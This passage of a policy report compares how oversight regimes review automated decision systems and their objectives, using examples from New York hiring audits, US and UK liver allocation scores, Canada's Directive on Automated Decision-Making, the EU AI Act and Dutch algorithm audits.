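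New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. In October the council also considered a bill that would let members of the public report breaches of the city's AI rules to the department and receive 25% of any money it recovered, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. The reward might lead to more complaints from employees, who know which tools their employer uses and how much weight it gives them. At the time of the hearing, Levine was stressing enforcement of existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

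### What the yearly date achieves

Under Local Law 144, an audit that is 13 months old has expired, even if the employer thinks it is still good enough. The federal Guidelines set no such date, so an employer can always argue that its old validity study is still adequate. Similarly, a bank's yearly reviewer could decide that the last validation still held. Local Law 144 has also made more than a hundred audits public. Because employers had to publish something, outsiders were able to find the made-up scores and the recycled data, and the Comptroller's staff had 32 companies to re-examine.

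But an employer begins the yearly audits only if it accepts that the law covers its tool. Employers with the worst results have the most to lose from publishing them, so they have the strongest reason to read the law's definition narrowly or to give the tool slightly less weight in their decisions. The audits may therefore occur mainly at companies that had little to fear from them.

Keeping the question narrow is defensible. The council wanted to expose discrimination, and it is unfair to criticise a bias audit for not being a validity study. Ratios are also simple to calculate and fairly easy to check. To find out whether a tool still suits a job, an auditor would need records of employees' performance and help from someone who knew the work, and many small employers could supply neither. The department had trouble checking the arithmetic and would have found validity studies far harder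 to check.

People may mistake a narrow audit for a broad one. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", which no set of impact ratios could establish. A manager who sees a new audit every year may assume that someone has also considered whether the tool is looking for the right people. No one is required to consider this, and an auditor who raised the question could not make the employer or the vendor change anything.

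Connecticut drew on New York's law but left out the audit requirement. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants the purpose of any automated tool that is a substantial factor in a decision about them, but they will not have to reconsider that purpose by any particular date.

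## Organ allocation scores and the committees that revise them

Donated livers are scarce, so doctors in the US and the UK use scores to decide who gets the next one. Unlike employers that use hiring tools, the bodies that allocate donated organs have permanent committees that meet to reconsider what their scores are for. These committees can propose changes to a score's aim and its formula.

### Ranking by urgency in the United States

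The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the US rules for organ allocation under federal supervision. Its liver committee proposes changes, and its board of directors votes on them. The committee considers "medical, scientific, and ethical aspects" of allocation, according to OPTN's *Liver & Intestinal Organ Transplantation Committee*, so it can discuss what an allocation score should achieve as well as how to calculate it.

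The present aim followed a dispute over sharing livers more widely, which the network tried and failed to settle for five years in the 1990s (OPTN, 2017). The US health secretary stepped in, and federal regulations followed in March 2000. They require allocation policies to seek the best use of donated organs and generally forbid giving patients priority because of where they live.

In February 2002 the network began ranking most adults by MELD, the model for end-stage liver disease. Waiting time had counted for a lot until then, which gave doctors a reason to put patients on the list early. MELD instead estimates how likely a patient is to die within three months without a transplant. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic had originally developed it to predict survival after a procedure that relieves high pressure in the veins around the liver. The first version used three blood tests:

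MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43.

Bilirubin builds up when the liver fails to clear it, INR rises when blood takes longer to clot, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. Scores run from 6 to 40, and a higher score means greater urgency. A patient with bilirubin of 4 mg/dL, an INR of 1.8 and creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL scores 5.2 + 6.6 + 1.7, plus a constant of 6.4, or about 20.

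HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, says in *Current policy & guidance* that the network generally offers a liver first to the most urgent patients at hospitals within a certain distance of the donor. Blood tests can understate the danger from some cancers and rare liver diseases. Patients with these conditions may get an exception score, according to UNOS, the non-profit that has long run the matching system.

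### Two revisions of MELD

People with advanced liver disease often retain water, which dilutes the sodium in their blood, and low sodium is a sign that they may die soon. In 2008 W. Ray Kim and colleagues reported that adding sodium to MELD improved its predictions. They built a new model from the records of people who joined the US waiting list in 2005 and tested it on those who joined in 2006. Of the 477 people in the second group who died within three months, 32 (7%) had a considerably higher score under the new model, perhaps high enough that they would have received a transplant.

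The network's board approved the change in June 2014, after public comment, and it took effect in January 2016, more than seven years after Kim's results appeared. For patients with an original score above 11, the new formula was

MELD-Na = MELD + 1.32 × (137 − Na) − 0.033 × MELD × (137 − Na),

where Na is the sodium level, which the formula treats as lying between 125 and 137. If the patient with a score of 20 has a sodium level of 127, the new score is 20 + 13.2 − 6.6, or about 27.

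The next revision dealt with a disadvantage to women. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman's kidneys can be in worse condition than a man's at the same creatinine level. In 2021 Kim and colleagues published MELD 3.0, based on people who joined the list from 2016 to 2018. It gives women 1.33 extra points, adds albumin, a blood protein, to the formula, and limits how much very high creatinine can raise a score.

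Overall accuracy barely rose, from 0.862 to 0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But among patients who died, the new score, MELD 3.0, moved a net 8.8% into a higher priority group, and women gained most. In a simulation, deaths on the waiting list fell 0.8%, from 7,850 to 7,788. The network consulted the public in early 2022, its board approved MELD 3.0 that June, and hospitals began using it in July 2023. HRSA lists reports on the results after three, six and twelve months.

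Neither revision changed the aim of giving livers to the most urgent patients first. MELD 3.0 did make access more equal, because part of women's disadvantage came from a formula that underestimated their risk.

The committee still looks for problems of this kind. In June 2025 it scored five ideas for new projects on criteria such as how many people they would affect and whether anyone could measure the results, according to its minutes (OPTN, 2025). One idea concerned terlipressin, a drug for kidney failure in people with liver disease. The drug can lower a patient's creatinine, and with it the MELD score, without repairing the liver. A useful new treatment might therefore move a patient down the queue. The committee considered changing hospitals' schedule for updating test results.

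### How the UK chose benefit

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three aims that the NHS considered for its own scheme. Ranking by need gives priority to the sickest patients, which keeps deaths on the waiting list low. Ranking by utility gives priority to the patients expected to live longest after a transplant. Ranking by benefit gives priority to those expected to gain the most extra life from one.

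In November 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, set up a temporary working unit to compare allocation schemes. The unit had to recommend the scheme with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). Those criteria favoured benefit over need, which covers only outcomes before the transplant, and utility, which covers only outcomes after it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and maximised life years across all patients in a simulation. The unit recommended benefit in November 2014.

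The National Liver Offering Scheme began on 20 March 2018. Before then, the local transplant centre got the first offer of a liver and gave it to its sickest suitable patient, according to a launch presentation by NHS Blood and Transplant. Under the new scheme, a computer ranks patients from across the UK by their transplant benefit score for the particular liver on offer:

A patient's benefit score is the number of days they are expected to live in the next five years with the offered liver, minus the number expected without it.

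The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. The highest possible score is about 1,826, the number of days in five years.

The score is used to allocate only some livers. It applies to livers from donors who died of brain death, while local centres still choose who gets a liver from a donor whose heart had stopped. When a liver reaches the main adult list, there is a 10% chance that the computer will offer it to a separate group of patients with less common problems, whom it ranks mainly by waiting time. In the scheme's first ninety months, UK surgeons carried out 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors. About 2,400 livers went to patients through offers ranked by benefit, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

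### What a five-year limit leaves out

The designers stopped at five years because they lacked data on longer survival, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups. PSC Support is a charity that represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties.

Suppose doctors knew exactly how long two patients would live.

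| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Life without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Life with a transplant | 30 years | 12 years |
| Full gain | 27 years | 11 years |
| Gain within five years | 2 years | 4 years |

The score counts 2 of the younger patient's 27 extra years and 4 of the older patient's 11, so the older patient ranks first.

That may be the right order. Without a transplant, the older patient will die within a year, while the younger one has three years in which another liver may become available, so both could survive. But if older patients keep joining the list and ranking higher, the younger one may wait until it is too late, and may be too ill to work in the meantime.

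If the limit were ten years, the younger patient would gain 7 years and the older patient 9, so the older patient would still come first. The younger patient would move ahead only if the limit were longer than 14 years. Predictions that far ahead are much less reliable, and a score that relied on them would push many older patients down the list.

### How the score treated different ages

In 2024 researchers published an analysis of how the score affected patients of different ages in practice. They began with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between December 2002 and November 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK waiting list. The researchers combined these patients' records with representative synthetic data, calculated benefit scores, and compared patients aged 25 to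 49 with those aged 60 or over. They measured disease severity with UKELD, the UK's counterpart to MELD.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group's median score was almost twice the younger group's, though the two groups were equally ill as measured by UKELD and two versions of MELD. Some older patients could expect an offer with a UKELD score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed one above 60.

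Nearly all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the groups. Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days, because most patients in both groups are expected to survive for most of the five years. The five-year limit therefore removes most of a younger patient's advantage after the operation. The NHS chose to rank patients by benefit, but between these age groups the score is much closer to a measure of need.

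The study does not prove that the predictions were wrong. UKELD and MELD leave out age, so two patients with the same severity score may have different chances of dying. The researchers noted that death rates became more equal across age groups after the scheme began, which suggests that older patients had been at a disadvantage. They also warned that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might have made the benefit predictions inaccurate. They studied patients from one centre and modelled scores without following the offers those patients actually received.

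National waiting times changed in the same direction. Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than those over 60. The gap later grew to either 156 days or more than 200. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*, an account of a BBC report, gives both figures.

AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* describes how Sarah Meredith, one of the younger patients, used an app to see how the algorithm treated her. It also quotes Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the Financial Times that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill". The Edinburgh figures suggest that he slightly overstated this, since younger patients could get priority if they were extremely ill.

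The seven patient groups asked NHS Blood and Transplant to consider quality of life and life gained beyond five years, and to publish a clear account of the calculation. The score counts only days alive, so patients' illness and distress don't affect it. One person who had received a transplant at 39 said they had waited more than three years, too ill to work for most of that time. Others had thought about suicide.

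### NHS Blood and Transplant's response

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, statisticians and liver specialists who had worked on the scheme, defended its results in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They describe how they tested the score on patients whose records they had not used to build it. They found that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, patients survived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplants did not get worse. They concluded that the scheme had met its objectives.

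This is good evidence that the scheme reduced deaths early on, but it does not address the complaint about age, because an average can improve while one group waits much longer. The paper also lists transparency and more equal access among the scheme's aims, and patients were complaining about both.

The early gains did not hold every year. Before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Afterwards the figure ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the scheme may not have caused the worst results.

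The committees kept adjusting the formula. When statisticians tried to update it with newer data, they got unexpected results, which they traced partly to their baseline year (NHS Blood and Transplant, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, 2021). The Liver Advisory Group, the main committee, agreed on a newer baseline in spring 2021, and the updated formula took effect in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussions in two committees, NHS Blood and Transplant stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. Attia, Rowe and Harrison had drawn attention to results that made no medical sense in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023). According to PSC Support, the formula was also adjusted to deal with an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer.

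None of these changes altered the scheme's aim, but a wider review did consider it. The reviewers surveyed patients and doctors about the scheme's goals and performance, and presented draft recommendations at two public webinars in September 2025. According to *NLOS*, the response to the draft from the charity PSC Support, the reviewers recommended a score based on need that would include quality of life and other clinical factors. They also recommended that the new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable, that NHS Blood and Transplant refine the scheme's objectives, and that patients be able to appeal.

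In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement it. Rowe had been one of the critics who wrote about the scheme's implausible results. Douglas Thorburn, whom Manas thanked for his work on the review, had co-written the paper defending the scheme. People on both sides of the dispute therefore had a part in replacing it. NHS Blood and Transplant enters 2027 with an agreed direction, but Manas gave no launch date, and in late 2025 the organisation was still analysing what effects the recommendations would have.

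### Whether to revise the formula or the aim

The remedy for younger patients depends on what went wrong. If biased data made older patients' chances without a transplant look worse than they were, there was a prediction gap, which statisticians could narrow with better data. The five-year limit created a proxy gap because the score measured only part of the life a transplant could add, and a longer limit would narrow that gap. But if a fair scheme should also spare people years of severe illness, or give everyone a similar chance of a liver, a purpose gap would remain even if the score predicted lifetime benefit perfectly.

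Ranking patients by need would not automatically help the young either. In the invented example, the 65-year-old would still come first because he or she would die sooner without a transplant. The proposal to stop using age in its present form matters more, because the two age groups in Edinburgh had the same median severity on scores that leave age out. If the 30-year-old had been on the list for two years and the 65-year-old for two months, ranking by waiting time would put the younger patient first, but the older one might die before another liver arrived.

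The British Liver Trust points out that most national schemes rank patients by need, which is easier to understand and predict. The drawback is that the sickest patients may not live as long after the operation. According to *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, US policy turned first to regional differences partly because some people are uncomfortable about basing treatment on outcomes after a transplant. Outcome data can at least show how many lives would be lost under each choice.

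### What the committees have that others lack

Transplant committees have unusually good evidence because transplant registries record what happens to patients on the list who do not get a liver. A bank, by contrast, does not learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The committees publish minutes and monitoring reports, so outsiders can check much of their work. The committees are also freer to question an aim than Ofqual was in 2020, because Ofqual had a legal duty to hold exam standards steady.

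The committees include people who see the consequences of the scores. Manas's bulletin reports that NHS Blood and Transplant has recruited patients for all its organ advisory groups, and that a meeting is now valid only if patients attend. The groups still advise on the largest decisions rather than make them. The liver review's recommendations went to the organisation's medical director and senior managers, who own the objective.

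The time that changes took varied enormously.

| Change | What changed | Evidence or agreement | In use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adds sodium to MELD | Formula | 2008 | January 2016 | Over 7 years |
| US adopts MELD 3.0 | Formula | 2021 | July 2023 | About 2 years |
| UK adopts benefit | Aim | November 2014 | March 2018 | Over 3 years |
| UK offers livers to urgent patients in the pandemic | Aim, temporarily | 27 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | None |
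| UK updates the benefit formula | Formula | Spring 2021 | October 2022 | About 18 months |

The pandemic decision shows that the UK could change the aim of its liver allocation in a day. NHS Blood and Transplant's medical team and the chair of the Liver Advisory Group agreed that centres could give a liver to any urgent patient, whether or not the computer had named them. Offers to named patients resumed on 9 July 2020. The decision required no new formula, and almost everyone could see why it was necessary.

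Permanent changes also depend on software. PSC Support complained that some adjustments to the scheme had not taken effect more than five years after the committees agreed on them, and called for better computer systems. Making changes too quickly is also risky. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to liver offers, which affected how many patients appeared on the list for each liver. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change eight days later.

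A committee's routine work can be slow even without such problems. The UK scheme's "five-year review" ended more than seven and a half years after the scheme began. In the US, the network's board decided in 2018 to replace its fixed categories of patients with a single points system, but the liver committee was still asking for public comments on the idea in the summer of 2024, according to OPTN (2024).

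Having the data also doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. Under the old rules, adults came first whenever the donor was 16 or older, and children waited five times as long as adults. The change followed pressure from doctors and families, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

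## Canadian and European rules on reviewing systems after launch

Canada and the European Union have written general rules about what organisations must check before they launch an automated system and while it runs, whereas transplant committees decide for themselves when to reconsider a score. Canada's rules cover federal departments. The EU's AI Act covers companies as well as public bodies, but its main duties have not yet taken effect.

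### How Canada rates a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when a federal department uses a system to make an administrative decision about someone, or to help an official make one. These include decisions about who may enter the country, who gets a benefit and who gets a public service job. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets management rules for the government, launched the directive in 2019. It last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability and the monitoring of systems, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

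The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* normally assigns responsibility to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system. This is a good choice for reviewing the system's objective because, unlike a bank's validators or New York's bias auditors, an assistant deputy minister can often change that objective, within the limits of the law that created the programme.

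That official must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system in one of four levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 75. A risk score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off the system's risk score.

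Suppose a system scores 90 of 169 points for risk, or 53%, which makes it Level III. If the department also earns 60 of the 75 points for reducing risk, the score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. Under the 2023 text, a person had to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II.

Under the instructions, a team that does not know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, where the team then gets the least credit, but not for questions about risk, where a department that knows less about its system may end up with a lower impact level and fewer duties.

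### The stated reasons and the peer review

In one part of the questionnaire, the department must explain why it wants to automate, what benefits it expects for clients and for itself, and how it expects the system to perform against its targets. The government added questions on this in 2023. Because departments must publish their assessments, a later reviewer has a record of the original reasons.

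But a department can explain why it is automating without explaining why it chose the objective. It might say that software will cut waiting times from 60 days to 20, but not why the software should sort applicants by their resemblance to people the department approved in the past. The reasons for automating also have little effect on the score. The questions on the project, which cover those reasons along with its legal authority and general risks, carry at most 22 of the 169 points, while the questions on data carry 55.

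From Level II upwards, the department must also commission a peer review and publish it, or a summary, before launch. The 2023 text required at least one expert for Levels II and III, and two for Level IV. An expert could be an academic, a researcher at a non-governmental organisation, a specialist elsewhere in government or a paid contractor. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out roles and good practice to make these reviews more consistent.

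In 2024 the secretariat proposed that reviewers examine the impact assessment as well as the system. A reviewer who reads the department's stated reasons can at least notice if they are weak. But the timing limits what peer review can do about an outdated objective, because the expert finishes the review before the system has made any decisions.

### What obliges a department to look again

Under the directive, a department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch. After that, it must review, approve and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes.

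The department chooses the review date. According to the government's guidance, a department may want to review more often if a system handles many cases, affects many people, has a high impact level, or operates in a quickly changing environment. A change in the environment is therefore a reason to schedule reviews more often, but it does not itself oblige anyone to start one.

In an invented example, a department uses a system during a recession to pick small businesses for fast grants. The objective is to get money out quickly, so the system favours firms with simple paperwork. When the recession ends, the department would do better to support firms likely to grow, but the system's functionality and scope have not changed. If the department has scheduled a review every four years and the recession ends in the first year, the system could run for three years with an outdated objective.

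Departments must also monitor outcomes on a schedule, to guard against unintended results and to check that the system complies with the law. This is mostly performance monitoring, but departments also have a broader duty to publish information on how effective and efficient the system is "in meeting program objectives". Under a rule like this, the city with the training course would have to report how many people found steady work, which would expose the proxy gap. The report would not expose a purpose gap, because the department would be reporting against the programme's existing objectives.

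The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft set of amendments, would have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrule the system, and use these records to correct problems. Complaints are a promising source of evidence because the people who make them don't have to accept the department's definition of success. For example, a grant applicant can object that the scheme rewards the wrong firms, a problem that no error rate would measure.

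The directive covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so older systems are partly exempt. According to the Government of Canada's 2024 guide to the directive's scope, only some changes to an older system require a new assessment. A department that leaves an older system unchanged may therefore never have to assess it, even though the reasons behind it have had the longest time to go out of date.

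The directive sets no fixed date for reviewing any system, but the government must review the directive itself every two years. That fixed schedule has worked well. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists four reviews since 2020, three of which led to amendments and one to new guidelines. *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, by government officials Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists the reasons for automation, peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges, and the 2023 amendments dealt with all three.

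### How many assessments departments have published

Departments were slow to publish assessments. An early report, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, found one published assessment and noted that the defence department had not done one. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later reported 18. By August 2024, more than five years after the launch, the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22. Nearly half came from the immigration department, according to the web version, *AI Governance on the Ground*.

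It is hard to say how many there should have been. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government's first register of AI systems, published in November 2025, lists 409 at 42 institutions. Twenty-two is about 5% of 409, but that is not a compliance rate, because the register came out 15 months after the count and includes projects at an early stage. Staff use 86% of the systems internally, which leaves about 57 with other users. But an internal tool can still help an officer decide on a visa, and the directive also covers simple rule-based systems that a register of AI might omit. As with New York's missing bias audits, an outsider cannot tell whether a department has broken the rule or was never subject to it.

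The register does little to settle this. Das and colleagues find that it describes technical capabilities and efficiency at length, but leaves out much about the discretion and training of the staff who use the systems and how they deal with uncertainty. They call the result "visibility without contestability". Readers of an entry learn that a system exists, but not whom to ask to change it.

There is even less evidence about whether departments update their assessments. The Government of Canada's Open Government Portal lists each assessment's release date and the date its record was last modified. The immigration department released its assessment for a work-permit system in September 2023 and modified the record on 22 November 2024. Canada had tightened its rules on post-graduation work permits three weeks earlier, so the department may have reconsidered the system. But Veterans Affairs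 modified its record for a disability-benefit system the day before, so the two changes look more like an edit to the catalogue than reassessments. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has an entry for the assessment's version number, which should make real updates easier to spot.

Officials knew that the system relied heavily on trust. Benoit Deshaies, who co-wrote the third review, told the World Privacy Forum that the assessments had improved over five years but were uneven in quality. The fourth review set out to "increase and verify" departments' compliance. It proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and sign a summary of how the system meets the directive, and that the secretariat publish a yearly digest of these summaries. Departments must now approve their assessments. As drafted, though,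 the signed summary was due before launch, so it would not have shown whether a department had checked the system since.

### The EU AI Act and a system's intended purpose

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that grades students, selects job applicants, scores people's creditworthiness or decides who qualifies for public benefits. The Act does not cover simple formulas that people wrote entirely by hand. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. An organisation that builds a system for its own use is both.

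The provider must define the system's intended purpose. This is the use the provider means it for, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Almost every later duty refers back to this purpose. If a vendor sells the city its tool for choosing who goes on the training course, the intended purpose might be "to help employment services predict which applicants will complete vocational courses".

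The provider must also document its target variable in more detail than any other rule in these cases requires. Its technical documentation must explain what the system is designed to optimise for, the reasons for the main design choices, and the provider's assumptions about what its data are supposed to measure. For the training tool, that should mean recording that course completion stands in for job prospects. The provider must keep the documents for ten years, so a regulator could check the assumption long afterwards. The city has no general right to see them, but it gets the instructions for use, which cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks.

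The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, with regular review and updating. It identifies and estimates the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, considers foreseeable misuse and what it has learned from systems already in use, and then adopts measures to reduce the risks. Through this process, a provider might discover that a purpose harms people in ways that no redesign can prevent. But the Act limits the process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or better technical information. If the training tool predicts completion well but the certificate has become worthless, the provider may see no risk of that kind to manage.

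Once the system is on the market, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. These include accuracy, robustness and data quality, each in relation to the system's intended purpose. A falling completion rate would show up in this monitoring. Providers must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

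### What the organisation using the system must do

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, including those on monitoring the system, and assign competent people to oversee it. These overseers must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output. The deployer must also make sure that any input data it controls suit the system's intended purpose. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or people's rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. A caseworker can therefore give a place on the course to an applicant the tool ranked low, but doing so does not change how the tool ranks later applicants.

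Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems. The assessment describes how the organisation will use the system "in line with its intended purpose", how long and how often it will do so, which groups the system will affect, how it might harm them, and what will happen if it does. If any of this changes or goes out of date during use, the organisation must update the assessment.

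That last requirement comes close to triggering a review of the system's objective, since an honest update would have to mention that a new group of people was losing out. But the assessment takes the system's purpose as given and covers harm to rights. Sending 100 people on a useless course wastes their time and the city's money but doesn't obviously infringe anyone's rights.

The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment already covers purpose more directly. Organisations first explain why they want an algorithm and which public values it should serve, then turn to data and rights. A report by the Government of the Netherlands (2024) on a pilot of this tool recommends exploring whether to align it with the AI Act's assessment, and clarifying how it relates to the other assessments that officials have to complete. It also suggests coordinating the work where several municipalities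 use the same algorithm. That would save effort, but towns may buy the same software for different reasons, so each town would still have to judge its own reasons itself.

### How a change of purpose reopens the process

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count.

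A deployer that makes a substantial modification legally becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The same happens if it repurposes a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, for a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants.

These rules stop a company from getting approval for a harmless use and then quietly moving to a dangerous one. They are much less helpful against a stale objective, because the process reopens when someone changes the purpose, and nobody has changed a stale objective. Under the Act, correcting the objective takes more work than leaving it alone. The city can keep its existing paperwork if it carries on predicting course completion, but if it realises that it should be selecting people who are likely to find steady work, it must persuade the vendor to build and reassess a different tool, or rebuild the tool and become a provider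 itself.

The rule is worth keeping despite the work it requires, because a new target variable can bring new errors and new unfairness. For example, a tool that predicts steady work might give lower scores to parents of young children when the old tool did not. But a city considering a new target has to take the work of complying into account, while its compliance file doesn't record the harm from keeping the old target.

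If national authorities find that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still poses a risk to people's rights or certain other public interests, they can require the provider or deployer to address it. This is probably their widest power under the Act to challenge a system that works as its provider intended. However, they must first learn of the problem, and they can't use this power merely because a system's objective has become pointless.

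### When the European duties apply

The Act's bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed in August. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them, mainly because the technical standards companies need were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. There is no record yet of how well organisations carry out these duties.

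Systems already in use when the European rules start will mostly be exempt unless someone significantly changes their design. Those intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. As in Canada, organisations have a reason to leave old systems unchanged.

The table compares the main duties. "Objective owner" here means the person or body that could change the objective if the check revealed a problem.

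| Duty | What kind of check it requires | Objective owner |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: reasons for automating | A limited objective review, before launch | Assistant deputy minister |
| Canada: peer review | Neither; an expert examines the system before launch | Assistant deputy minister; the expert only advises |
| Canada: scheduled update of the assessment | Neither by itself, though it brings the stated reasons back into view | Assistant deputy minister |
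| Canada: monitoring and reports on effectiveness | Performance monitoring, including against programme objectives | Assistant deputy minister |
| EU: risk management | Neither; a review of harms from a given purpose | Provider |
| EU: monitoring after sale | Performance monitoring | Provider |
| EU: deployer's monitoring | Performance monitoring | Provider; the deployer can stop using the system |
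| EU: fundamental rights assessment | Neither; a review of effects on rights | Deployer, for its own use of the system |
| EU: new conformity assessment | Neither; a check on a change someone has already made | Provider |

Canada's rules assign reviews to someone who can change the system's objective but hardly require that person to reconsider it. The EU's rules require more continuous checking but assign most of it to the provider, which knows what the system optimises but may not know that a city's needs have changed.

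### What Dutch auditors found

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring model, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. That month the Netherlands Court of Audit, an independent body that examines central government, published a framework for auditing algorithms. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it applied the framework to nine algorithms the government was using.

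The auditors looked for algorithms that directly affected people or businesses and seemed to have a high risk of mistakes. They also wanted a range of policy areas and techniques, from simple decision rules to image analysis. Because they looked for risky cases, their results do not give a failure rate for the government as a whole.

The auditors tested each algorithm on governance and accountability, on the model and its data, on privacy, and on general IT controls such as who could access it. They considered ethical questions in all four areas. Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six had problems such as weak control over the algorithm's performance, possible bias and unauthorised access. The police, for example, did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm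 that assesses passport photos and had too little control over its quality.

These are serious faults, and an agency that filled in its own questionnaire might easily have missed or excused them. But most of them concern how the agencies managed their systems, and the auditors took the systems' aims as given. The governance tests covered whether an agency had made clear what its algorithm was for, so an agency could pass even if that purpose was outdated.

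The auditors recommended that agencies write down who is responsible for what, check regularly for bias and keep monitoring their algorithms. In December 2022 the government opened a public register of algorithms. Progress after that seems to have been uneven. In the court's later survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems, of which 5% were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was performing as expected. An organisation that does not know whether a system meets its existing objective is unlikely to have asked whether the objective is still right.

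### Self-assessment or outside checks

The main argument for letting organisations assess themselves is that they know their own programmes and have the authority to change them. The head of a grants programme knows that the recession has ended and can change what the programme rewards. An auditor who visits once may not know the history or the politics. Flexible timing also saves effort. A department with a simple system for renewing fishing permits would learn little from a full review every year, just as small US banks gained little from revalidating stable models.

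Outside checks are also scarce. The Dutch auditors examined nine algorithms in depth, while a later survey found 433 AI systems. Canada's register lists a similar number. No audit office could investigate all of them every few years, so the people who run the systems will have to do most of the reviews.

The objection to self-assessment is that it gives the most discretion to the people with the most to lose if it finds a problem. A Canadian department sets its own review schedule, answers its own questions and benefits from not knowing about a risk. The EU also relies on self-assessment more than its reputation suggests. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

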